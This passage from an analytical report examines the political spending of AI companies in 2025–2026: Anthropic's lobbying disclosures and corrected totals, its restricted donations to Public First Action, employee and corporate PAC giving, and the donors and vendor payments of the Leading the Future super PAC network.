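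Anthropic reported that its lobbyists had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House Office. It didn't list the Defense Department, although it was in a dispute with the department at the time and named defence procurement as a lobbying subject. The two sides may still have been talking, because companies must list only the bodies that their registered lobbyists contacted. A meeting between Dario Amodei and a cabinet secretary, for example, might not appear. In the following quarter, Anthropic also listed the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Axios.

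### Former officials and party-linked firms

The report lists seven lobbyists, all of whom used to work in government. A company must disclose a lobbyist's earlier government jobs only when it first lists that person, and three of the seven were new. Anthony Cimino had worked for the House Financial Services Committee. Benjamin Merkel had worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, for more than a decade, and then spent a year as the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate. Justin Maturo had worked in the Defense Department under Biden and for several House members, most recently as deputy chief of staff to Derek Tran, a Democrat, until January 2026.

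Legilist reports the earlier careers of the other four. Jared Powell was chief of staff to Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who then chaired the House committee that handles most technology bills. Mary Croghan worked in the first Trump White House, Leah Harrelson Graham worked in George W. Bush's, and Brian Peters worked for the Democrat Jay Inslee. The team has three people with Republican backgrounds, three with Democratic ones, and Cimino.

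David Sacks had accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", the Washington Examiner reported. Two of the three new lobbyists did come from the Biden administration. But Anthropic has also paid quite a few Republicans, which it would have little reason to do if it hoped to revive Biden's policies against their party's wishes. The Examiner found that Anthropic had paid nearly $1 million since 2023 to two firms founded by Republican lobbyists, Aquia Group and Continental Strategy. Tower 19, which is aligned with Democrats, had received about $250,000. Anthropic had also just hired Avenue Solutions, which advertises its long relationships with Democratic members of Congress.

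Anthropic hired another firm, Fierce Government Relations, soon after Sacks's attack of October 2025. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic took effect on November 1. Legis1, a legislative data service, describes Fierce as having access to Republican leaders, and one of the six lobbyists Fierce assigned had been policy director for Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman. The timing suggests that Anthropic was trying to repair its standing with the party in power, though it may have planned the contract before the attack. Anthropic added Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid in January 2026, according to a registration held by the Clerk of the House (2026). Navigators Global has also registered to lobby for the company, according to Congress.wiki.

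All this is normal for a large company that wants access to both parties, whether it hopes to shape a law in its own favour or to explain a good one to sceptical Republicans.

### Why the published totals are too high

The Washington Examiner put Anthropic's total lobbying spending from 2023 to the end of 2025 at just over $5.1 million. The yearly figures of $210,000, $720,000 and $3.13 million add up to only about $4.06 million.

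The gap almost certainly comes from counting outside firms' fees twice. The Examiner's figures for the three main firms add up to nearly $1.25 million. Adding that to the $3.85 million Anthropic reported for 2024 and 2025 gives about $5.1 million. But under the official guidance that LexBlog summarises, the $3.85 million should already include the firms' fees for those two years. Only the $210,000 from 2023, before Anthropic filed its own reports, should be added. Double counting would also explain why the Examiner gives $1.18 million and $1.1 million for the last two quarters of 2025, when Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000.

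Legis1 put the total at $4.94 million, made up of $3.92 million for Anthropic's own team and $1.02 million for outside firms. This total appears to contain a second mistake, which is counting one quarter twice. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended it to $920,000. Its reports up to September 2025 add up to $3.92 million only if both versions are counted. Without either kind of double counting, the total by that date was about $3.2 million, so Legis1's figure was more than 50% too high.

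POGO's combined figure probably has the same problem. If $7.5 million was a 23% increase, POGO must have counted about $6.1 million in spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports for that quarter total $4.42 million. Outside fees could easily explain the difference, in which case POGO's estimate of $37 million for the three companies since the start of 2024 is also too high.

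Anthropic's corrected lobbying total from 2023 to June 2026 is about $7.6 million. The correction lowers the total but doesn't weaken the case that lobbying grew quickly. The Examiner reported a 511% increase, from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million in late 2025. Anthropic's own reports show a 740% increase over the same period, from $100,000 to $840,000.

### What the subjects show about motive

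The 16 entries in the report for early 2026 sort roughly as follows.

| Group | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and conduct rules | 3 | AI legislation, regulations and standards; user wellbeing; the KIDS Act |
| Export controls | 3 | Export controls and distillation; a Biden-era rule on chip exports; the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| Commercial matters | 5 | Energy; supply chains and permitting; procurement and acceptable use; defence spending bills; health care |
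| Jobs and the economy | 2 | The workforce; a bill for a commission on the future economy |
| Mixed or unclear | 3 | Reliability, infrastructure and national security together; national security alone; the federal budget |

Commercial matters are the largest group, and other records show a similar pattern. According to Congress.wiki, Aquia Group's filings for Anthropic cover infrastructure, export controls, procurement and the GAIN AI Act, a bill about who gets priority in buying advanced chips. For the third quarter of 2025, Legis1 highlights export policy, faster permits for data centres and funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

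The number of entries on a topic is a poor measure of the effort spent on it. One phone call about permits takes up as much space in a report as three months of work on safety standards. A company whose leaders sincerely fear AI also needs electricity and customers, so it would list energy and procurement just as a purely profit-seeking company would. The mix of topics is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. It does count against the views that Anthropic lobbies only to warn about danger or mostly to get its rivals regulated. Faster permits, for instance, would help OpenAI and Google at least as much as Anthropic.

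The charge of regulatory capture mainly concerns rules for frontier models, and only one entry, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", clearly covers them. Anthropic named no frontier safety bill by number. Lobbying on these rules could have accounted for most of the $1.56 million or a small fraction of it.

The entry on procurement is hard to sort because it also mentions "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy". Axios identifies these as the central issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could do with the company's models in classified work. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, which would have tempted a company that cared only about sales to drop its limits on military use. Keeping those limits is some evidence of conviction, and better evidence than anything in the list of subjects, although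 a reputation for principle can also attract customers and staff.

"Export controls" is also ambiguous. Anthropic publicly supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and its models became unavailable while the company rushed to negotiate. Anthropic's lobbying report for that quarter lists export controls, which could refer to the chip restrictions it supported, the restrictions it wanted lifted from its own products, or both.

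### Why the spending grew

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown partly because the company has. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic spent about $2.4 million on lobbying in those months, it spent roughly 14 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. A company of this size could double its lobbying without much strain, and more federal decisions affect it than when it was small.

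Growth across the AI industry explains some of the rise as well. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Lobbyists and policy experts attributed the increase to more political fights and to AI companies building a permanent presence in Washington. If Anthropic had also doubled its spending over the year, it would have spent about $2.6 million in the half year. It spent $3.53 million, which leaves roughly $1 million to be explained.

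Anthropic's disputes with the government are a plausible reason for some of the growth in its lobbying spending. Spending rose 86% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, when the fight with the Pentagon broke out and Anthropic added the disputed subjects to its lobbying report. It rose again in the quarter when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Much of this lobbying was probably defensive. But spending had already more than doubled in the spring of 2025, before these disputes. The proposed ban on state AI laws is a likelier reason for that increase, and opposing it was plainly an attempt to influence regulation.

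The Next Web links the record spending of 2026 to plans by Anthropic and OpenAI to sell stock to the public, which gave both companies a reason to want a friendly reception in Washington. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Investors dislike unresolved fights with the government, so the sale may have made the company more eager to settle them. The sale looks weaker as a separate cause of the spending, because lobbying had been growing quickly since 2024.

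The remaining explanation, which critics favour, is that Anthropic is trying to shape the rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes a very small group of companies, executives and investors that profit from AI and are paying to influence how governments regulate it. The centre, which campaigns against the power of money in politics, includes both Anthropic and OpenAI in that group. The centre is right that Anthropic wants to influence regulation, but so does every other company in the comparison.

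Antitrust, which Gold found among the subjects that AI labs raised in the third quarter of 2026, is a more awkward case for Anthropic's defenders. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. "Moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. An agreement among the leading labs to slow down could work like a cartel, protecting their position while they held back. It could also be the only way for companies that fear the technology to slow down without losing to a rival that doesn't. Readers of a lobbying report couldn't distinguish between these possibilities from the word "antitrust" alone.

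## Anthropic's donations to Public First Action and its employees' giving

Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, its largest political expense and about five times what it spent on federal lobbying from 2023 to June 2026. Much less is public about these gifts than about the lobbying. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic's announcements, the filings of the super PACs that Public First Action funds, and a few reporters who asked about the gifts' terms.

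### Public First Action and its three super PACs

Carson and Stewart founded the group in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). They planned to spend on elections from the start. In the Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*, published before Anthropic had donated, Carson said they had talked to donors about how to counter the "unmatched election spending" of people who oppose AI safeguards. They wanted to raise $50 million.

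The nonprofit buys advertising and funds three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads according to a tracker run by Citation Needed, backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans. Public First PAC may support either party but has mostly passed money to other political committees. In the first half of 2026, it took in $4.9 million, sent them $4.34 million and bought no campaign advertising of its own, according to Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

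Jobs and Democracy PAC is by far the largest of the three. It had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to the *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI. About $15.4 million came from Public First Action and $4.05 million from Public First PAC. Voters can therefore trace about three quarters of the committee's money only as far as Public First Action, a nonprofit.

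A few donors are public because they gave directly to the super PACs. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, gave $500,000, and employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Adobe gave smaller sums. The rest are mostly unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that by the end of March, the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs from anonymous donors other than Anthropic. The article pointed out that the nonprofit lists transparency among its top priorities for AI companies. Cohen replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard", which is true, but it weakens the nonprofit's complaint that Leading the Future isn't open about its aims.

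### The two gifts and the limit on them

Anthropic announced its first $20 million donation to Public First Action in a post on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) warned that attackers already use AI to automate cyberattacks, that later models might help people make dangerous weapons, and that powerful systems could act against their users' intentions. It cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. It complained that "vast resources" had gone to opposing political organizations and said that Public First Action was working to fill the gap. It denied that the policies it supported would benefit it as a developer.

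Anthropic gave the second $20 million on July 21. Anthropic (2026) said the case for safeguards had grown stronger since February. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company now thought transparency rules alone were not enough and wanted governments to be able to block the release of a dangerous model.

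In July, Anthropic also said that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Anthropic had not mentioned this limit in its February post.

Much of the press had assumed that Anthropic's money was for elections. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reported the February gift as help for congressional candidates. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) attributed $450,000 in spending on Alex Bores to a committee that Anthropic backed. By July, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called the recipient a lobbying organization. The early mistake was easy to make because the best-known organization on the other side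 was Leading the Future, so the gap that Anthropic wanted to fill looked like a gap in election money.

Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected these reports for two months. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the limit in April, but only because Transformer had asked Anthropic whether its gift complied with the rules for government contractors. Federal law bars contractors from contributing to any party, committee or candidate for federal office, and Anthropic had won its Pentagon contract in July 2025.

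The Washington Examiner had warned that a contractor could get around this ban by giving through a nonprofit. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for Public Citizen, told the newspaper that earmarking money for a super PAC in this way would still be illegal, but that the FEC tends to ignore such violations. Even when a contractor, the Hamilton Company, gave $300,000 directly to a super PAC, the FEC fined it only $56,000.

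Anthropic therefore had a good legal reason to restrict its gift, so the restriction is weak evidence that it wanted to stay out of elections. A company that wanted credit for staying out would probably have mentioned the limit in February. Anthropic's silence about the limit also helped Public First Action. As Transformer noted, politicians and other donors believed that a rich company was backing the group's campaigns, which gave the group some of the deterrent effect of election money without spending it.

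Anthropic's description of the limit also changed. In April, its spokesperson said that the gift could not be used to influence "federal elections", but in July the company said the limit covered state and local candidates as well. The difference matters because Public First Action launched advertisements on the day of the February gift supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. A limit on federal elections alone would have let the group pay for these with Anthropic's money. The broader limit would have ruled that out unless the group could treat the advertisements as education about Blackburn's work on children's online safety. Neither organization has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether the spokesperson gave a short version in April or the two organizations tightened the terms later.

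### How a restricted gift can free other money

Even if Public First Action obeys the limit, Anthropic's gifts could still increase the group's election spending, because a group that receives money for one purpose can move its own money to another.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has $30 million from donors who set no conditions. It plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only.

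| | No gift | Gift, and the group moves its own money | Gift, and the group keeps its plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | $15 million | $20 million | $35 million |
| Elections | $15 million | $30 million | $15 million |

If the group moves its own money, it pays for all its education work with the gift and has $30 million left for elections, which doubles its election spending. If the group keeps its plans, its election spending doesn't change. In both cases, an auditor would find every dollar of the company's gift in the education budget.

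There is a ceiling on how much money a gift can free in this way:

election money freed ≤ the smaller of the gift and the group's own planned education spending

In the example, the gift could free up at most $15 million, and the other $5 million has to pay for extra education work. If the group had planned to spend only $2 million on education, the gift could free up only that $2 million, and the remaining $18 million would go to extra education work.

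Tax law could also make an education gift useful to a campaigning group. Election work cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, and Transformer explains that people have usually taken this to mean it must be less than half of the group's spending. If transfers to super PACs count in full as election work, Public First Action had to spend more than $15.4 million on other things to send that amount to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic's first $20 million, spent on education, would have met that requirement by itself. Without it, donors who cared mainly about candidates would have had to fund the education work too, or give directly to the super PACs and have their names published.

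### When the limit has force

The public figures suggest that Public First Action did not need Anthropic's gift to free up money for elections, at least up to the summer. Anthropic had given $20 million of the more than $80 million that the group said it had raised by June 30, so other donors had given about $60 million. By then the nonprofit had passed roughly $15 million to its super PACs, counting Transformer's estimate for the months to March and the second-quarter transfers that Axios reported. The other donors' money could have covered all those transfers with about $45 million left over. The group therefore had little reason to break the limit, which makes it easy to believe that it complied.

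That conclusion depends on the $60 million being available for campaigns. Some of it may have been pledged but not yet paid, and other donors may have set conditions like Anthropic's. The group may also have been saving for later elections, in which case Anthropic's gift could free money that the group won't spend until 2028.

A restriction on a gift limits a group most when the gift is much larger than what the group would have spent on education anyway, or when the group has little unrestricted money to shift elsewhere. In April, Transformer wrote that Public First Action might be short of money it could use on elections, and called it "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". That judgement now looks wrong, because by December 1 Jobs and Democracy PAC alone had reported $18.49 million in independent expenditures, most of it supporting Bores.

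What Anthropic's money can pay for also depends on how the agreement defines influencing an election. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Josh Gottheimer, a sitting congressman, and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The tax authorities might not count this as political activity, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. If the agreement uses the same definition, Anthropic's money could pay for such an advertisement directly.

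Anthropic and Public First Action could settle most of these questions by publishing the agreement and the group's budgets from before and after the February gift. The agreement would show what the money can be spent on. The budgets would help show whether education spending rose by about $20 million or the group moved its own money into elections. An audit of Anthropic's money alone would not be enough, so the group would also have to disclose how much of its other money came with conditions, which it could do as a single total without naming donors.

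### Anthropic's share of the money

Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of Public First Action's funds by June 30, or $20 million out of a little over $80 million. This assumes that the group had received the full $80 million and that no dollar was counted twice. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first gift by that date.

The July gift raised Anthropic's share to at most 40%, or $40 million of $100 million, which assumes nobody else gave after June. Other donors probably did, since the group said it had raised $20 million in the last ten days of June. If they gave another $20 million, Anthropic's share would be a third.

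Anthropic's share would be higher if the group's $80 million total counted about $15 million in transfers twice, once at the nonprofit and again at the super PACs. The true total would then be about $65 million, and Anthropic's share would be about 31% at the end of June and 47% after the July gift. Unpaid pledges would raise the share further.

Anthropic is therefore the largest known donor but probably not the source of most of the money. Calling Public First Action "Anthropic's super PAC" is wrong for more than one reason. Still, a group that gets about 40% of its funds from one company has good reason to keep that company happy, whether or not the gifts come with conditions.

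Some of the anonymous donors could also have ties to Anthropic. Its founders, early employees and investors include some very rich people, who could give to the nonprofit without the public finding out. If they had supplied a quarter of the other $60 million, for example, the company and people close to it would account for $55 million of the $100 million. There is no public evidence that they did, but the group could rule it out only by disclosing more about its donors.

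### What employees gave

The contractor ban applies to companies, not to their employees. Transformer's *Anthropic* page counts $5.29 million in employee donations to AI-related groups and to candidates, separately from the company's $40 million.

| Recipient | Employees' gifts |
|---|---|
| Public First PAC | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores | $790,000 |
| The campaigns of seven Democratic candidates | $780,000 |
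| AnthroPAC | $360,000 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $105,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $100,000 |

Most of this money arrived in a few weeks. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* had found just over $880,000 in gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March. Dario Amodei then gave $1 million to Public First PAC on May 4, and five colleagues added $2,154,900 in June. The largest June gift was $999,900, from Peter Lofgren, a researcher. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the company, gave $400,000. Together, the six donors gave 93% of what the committee raised that quarter.

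While Anthropic was keeping its own money out of elections, its chief executive and staff were paying for campaigns through the same network by giving to Public First PAC, which was free to spend their donations that way. According to its filing, the PAC had about $446,000 at the start of April. By June 3, before any of the five colleagues had given, it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, so at least $850,000 of that must have come from Amodei. Four of the colleagues then gave about $2.15 million in total between June 8 and June 11, and on June 12 Public First PAC sent Jobs and Democracy PAC another $2 million.

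Legally, Amodei's $1 million is a personal gift, as is the Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future. Readers may reasonably suspect that a chief executive's political gifts are connected to the company, but the same suspicion then applies to the gifts of OpenAI's president.

Employees of Anthropic's competitors gave to the same side. A Google DeepMind employee gave Public First PAC $250,000. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that two OpenAI employees gave $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supported Bores, and that another gave $200,000 to Dream NYC. These donors had no obvious financial reason to want rules that favour Anthropic over their own employers. Their gifts are some evidence that people in the industry fund this cause because they are concerned about AI, which makes it more plausible that Anthropic's employees share the concern. The gifts don't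 rule out self-interest among Anthropic's employees, many of whom own stock, and they are little help in explaining why the company itself gave.

### AnthroPAC's gifts to both parties

AnthroPAC, Anthropic's corporate PAC, had raised $403,937 by October 14, about 1% of what the company gave Public First Action, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). A bipartisan board oversees the PAC, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

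The committee gave $198,250 to 81 candidates. Republicans received $104,000, or 52%, and Democrats $94,250. The committee also gave $15,000 to each of the four party committees that work on House and Senate elections.

Its choices look like those of an ordinary corporate PAC. The recipients include Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee that handles most technology bills. Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Patty Murray, the former boss of one of Anthropic's lobbyists, each received $3,500. Derek Tran, the former boss of another Anthropic lobbyist, received $1,500. Such gifts help a company's lobbyists get invited to fundraisers and have their calls returned, though no member of Congress will change a vote on AI for $3,500.

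All seven candidates in Transformer's count of employees' direct gifts are Democrats, and the largest sums went to Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Employees seem to have given directly to help elect champions of AI safety, while AnthroPAC spread its gifts among politicians in both parties who already had power.

### The claim about $200 million for Democrats

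Critics have also claimed that "Anthropic donors" gave $200 million to Democrats, which is misleading because neither the company nor its staff gave that sum. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, from 2025, gave an earlier version of the figure and openly combined gifts from the chief executive, board members and investors over several elections. The $200 million figure probably comes from the same kind of count.

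Amodei gave a little over $214,000 of the $174 million, or about 0.1%. Most of the money the newspaper itemised came from people who had made their fortunes elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, had given Democrats more than $20 million before joining Anthropic's board in May 2025. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $5.6 million to Joe Biden's campaign in 2020, when Amodei still worked at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist. These gifts total about $64 million, and the newspaper did not break down the other $110 million.

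This method holds a company responsible for everything its investors do, even before they invested. It would also count Marc Andreessen's political gifts as spending by every startup in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio. The total might reflect the social circles of Anthropic's backers, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic spends on politics.

Anthropic's employees do favour Democrats. About nine tenths of the $5.29 million went to Democratic candidates, to super PACs supporting them, or to Public First PAC, which passed most of it to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That count covers only AI-related recipients, so it misses some money for Republicans. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Blackburn's campaign for governor. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*,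 notes that Brown's earlier donations did not go to Republicans and the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to win over the Trump administration.

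## Leading the Future and the money behind it

Leading the Future's founders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, also saw themselves as a counterweight. Announcing the network in August 2025, they said that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and that their side would be "the counterforce", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Supporters of regulation had well-known scientists on their side, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no comparable election fund; Public First appeared three months later.

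The founders promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States or make it harder to spread AI's benefits. They planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and three of those four states now have laws on frontier models. A year later the group still opposed rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026). Almost any rule delays development a little, so which rules the group opposes depends largely on what it considers undue.

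### How the parts work together

The lead super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects nearly all the network's money but leaves the campaigning to two sister super PACs that it funds. Think Big supports Democrats, and American Mission supports Republicans. The lead PAC gave each $5 million on December 15, 2025, another $5 million on February 24, 2026, and $10 million in the following quarter. It had reported no independent expenditures of its own by June 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*.

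The sister committees' mission statements are nearly identical apart from the party's name. Campaign Legal Center (2026) noted in a complaint to the FEC that each backs candidates with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision" and opposes those without one. The split lets American Mission present itself to Republican primary voters as a group that supports only Republicans, even though it and Think Big draw their money from the same account.

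Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* argues that passing money through several committees obscures its source. The effect is small for the super PACs because anyone can trace the transfers to named donors. The same tracker records $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. Think Big spent $18.7 million, American Mission $16.3 million, and Building the Future, a late addition that supports candidates who favour data centres, $2.5 million. Half of the total supported Republicans and 28% supported Democrats. The other 22%, or $8.2 million, went on opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores.

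The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, is much harder to trace. Rozen reported that it has used social media ads to ask Congress for a national standard in place of separate state laws. Campaign Legal Center's complaint also cites a Wired report that the nonprofit pays lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry. Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, also runs the Digital First Project, a technology policy group. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* examines that group's links to Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Moffatt runs.

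NOTUS reported that the lead super PAC gave Build American AI $5 million in 2025, but that is inconsistent with the super PAC's spending totals. Through March 2026 it had spent $24.39 million, including $20 million to the two sister committees and $3 million to a state committee in Florida. That leaves at most $1.39 million for Build American AI and the super PAC's own costs. If Build American AI has spent many millions, as seems likely, most of the money must have come from undisclosed donors who gave to it directly.

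### Who gave the money

The table combines Citation Needed's list of donors with details from NOTUS and Transformer.

| Donor | Amount | Date | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | $12.5 million, twice | August 22, 2025 and February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Ben Horowitz | $12.5 million, twice | August 22, 2025 and February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
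| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, an investor | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big |
| Joe Lonsdale's company, Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | 2025 | American Mission |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 2025 | Leading the Future |

Four people therefore gave $75 million of about $75.9 million, or 99%. Conway and Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, were well-known backers at the launch but gave very little of the money.

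Some reports credit the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz to their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Rozen describes it as a combined gift from the founders and the firm, which is probably the safest description. The distinction matters little in practice, because the two men lead the firm and its investments would benefit from the policies the network supports.

Perplexity's gift was small, but awkward for a company that Transformer describes as a government contractor barred from spending on elections. Transformer reports that the money came through Perplex AI, a technically separate entity. Anthropic, which faces the same ban, put a condition on its gifts to keep them out of elections. Perplexity's approach put company money directly into a super PAC, but it also made the gift publicly visible.

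### The announced totals and the filings

Federal filings account for much less money than the network said it had raised.

| | Announced by the network | Outside money in the super PACs' filings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $125 million | about $51 million | about $74 million |
| Spring 2026 | more than $140 million | about $76 million | about $64 million |

Between the two announcements, the total the network claimed rose by about $15 million, while the total in its filings rose by $25 million. The first announced total must therefore have included at least some of the $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave in February 2026, before they paid it. The $125 million that the network said it had "raised" almost certainly included pledges.

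Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The second half never came, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The couple's promised $50 million and the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz would add up to $100 million, about what the network claimed to have in commitments at its launch. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the launch figure consisted mostly of promises by two pairs of donors to pay in two instalments.

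If the $140 million included the Brockmans' missing $25 million, about $39 million would remain unexplained. Build American AI and state committees could have received some or all of it, but nobody outside the network can check.

Two other published totals don't independently support the larger figures. Campaign Legal Center's complaint refers to "over $125 million" and lists donors whose gifts add up to $125.1 million. It appears to count the same $50 million twice, once as a gift from Andreessen Horowitz and again as $25 million from each founder. Without the repeat, the list comes to $75.1 million, in line with the filings. Citation Needed's combined total of $80.8 million is about $5 million too high because it includes a transfer that Think Big received from the lead super PAC.

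The lead super PAC has also raised very little since February 2026. It had $51.1 million at the end of March, gave away $20 million over the next three months, and finished June with $31.5 million, so it can have received almost no new money in that time. Public First's spokesperson said in October that the network's "biggest backers are walking away", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This is true of the Brockmans, but Andreessen and Horowitz had given $50 million by then and may just have thought that was enough, since the network still had $34 million shortly before the election.

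### OpenAI and its president

OpenAI has given nothing to Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 1, 2026), the company said it had made no donations to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It added that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations", and that Brockman and his wife had supported the group in a personal capacity.

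It is therefore wrong to call the network "OpenAI's super PAC" or Public First "Anthropic's super PAC". OpenAI is more clearly separate in one respect, because Anthropic gave $40 million of company money to the other side's nonprofit. But OpenAI's president still has an interest in the company when he donates his own money, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of the network's largest donors, is an OpenAI investor.

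OpenAI and the network don't always agree on methods. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts the network's campaign to override the states with a state-by-state route that OpenAI's top strategist calls "reverse federalism". But OpenAI had supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, so its views were close to the network's when Brockman first donated.

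Many OpenAI employees did not accept that the gift was a private matter. The Wall Street Journal found that some criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of the June statement on the day it came out. The statement went beyond a denial, saying that political groups working on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like a popular movement.

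About ten days later, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about how the group kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. In May he had told an interviewer that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. He never announced the change publicly, and it became widely known only when the New York Times reported it on September 30. In July, some OpenAI employees pledged a combined total of over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC.

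Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind. His message partly supports this, since it mentions the effect on colleagues but no new view about AI policy. It also counts against the idea that his giving was a disguised company programme. A company would be unlikely to let such a programme cause a quarrel among its own staff, though it might well end the programme if it became embarrassing.

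Brockman has said that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". In the autumn of 2026, he and five other technology executives signed President Trump's AI safety agreement, which commits their companies to work with independent auditors. But because the agreement is voluntary, someone who thinks government rules would do more harm than good could consistently sign it and fund Leading the Future. Brockman's signature is therefore weak evidence of whether he would support binding law.

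Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been blunter about the results. In October 2026 he told Politico that the AI industry's political spending was clearly not working, according to a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026). Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, read the remark as an admission of failure. Altman had his own reasons to criticise the spending, since OpenAI was preparing to sell stock to the public and the best-known AI super PAC was causing it trouble through a donation that OpenAI said it had nothing to do with. His criticism was also aimed at the whole industry, including the people at Anthropic who paid for campaigns.

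### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future is fairly open about who funds its super PACs but secretive about whom they pay. On October 30, 2025, someone registered two companies in Delaware, Lantern Production Consultants and Summit Ridge Media Group. By the end of April 2026, Think Big had paid Lantern about $6.5 million, 96.8% of its spending, and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge about $4.1 million, 94.4% of its spending. By late October 2026, the payments had reached $21.3 million to Lantern and $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Intercept. The combined $38.7 million is about half of all the outside money the network's super PACs have reported.

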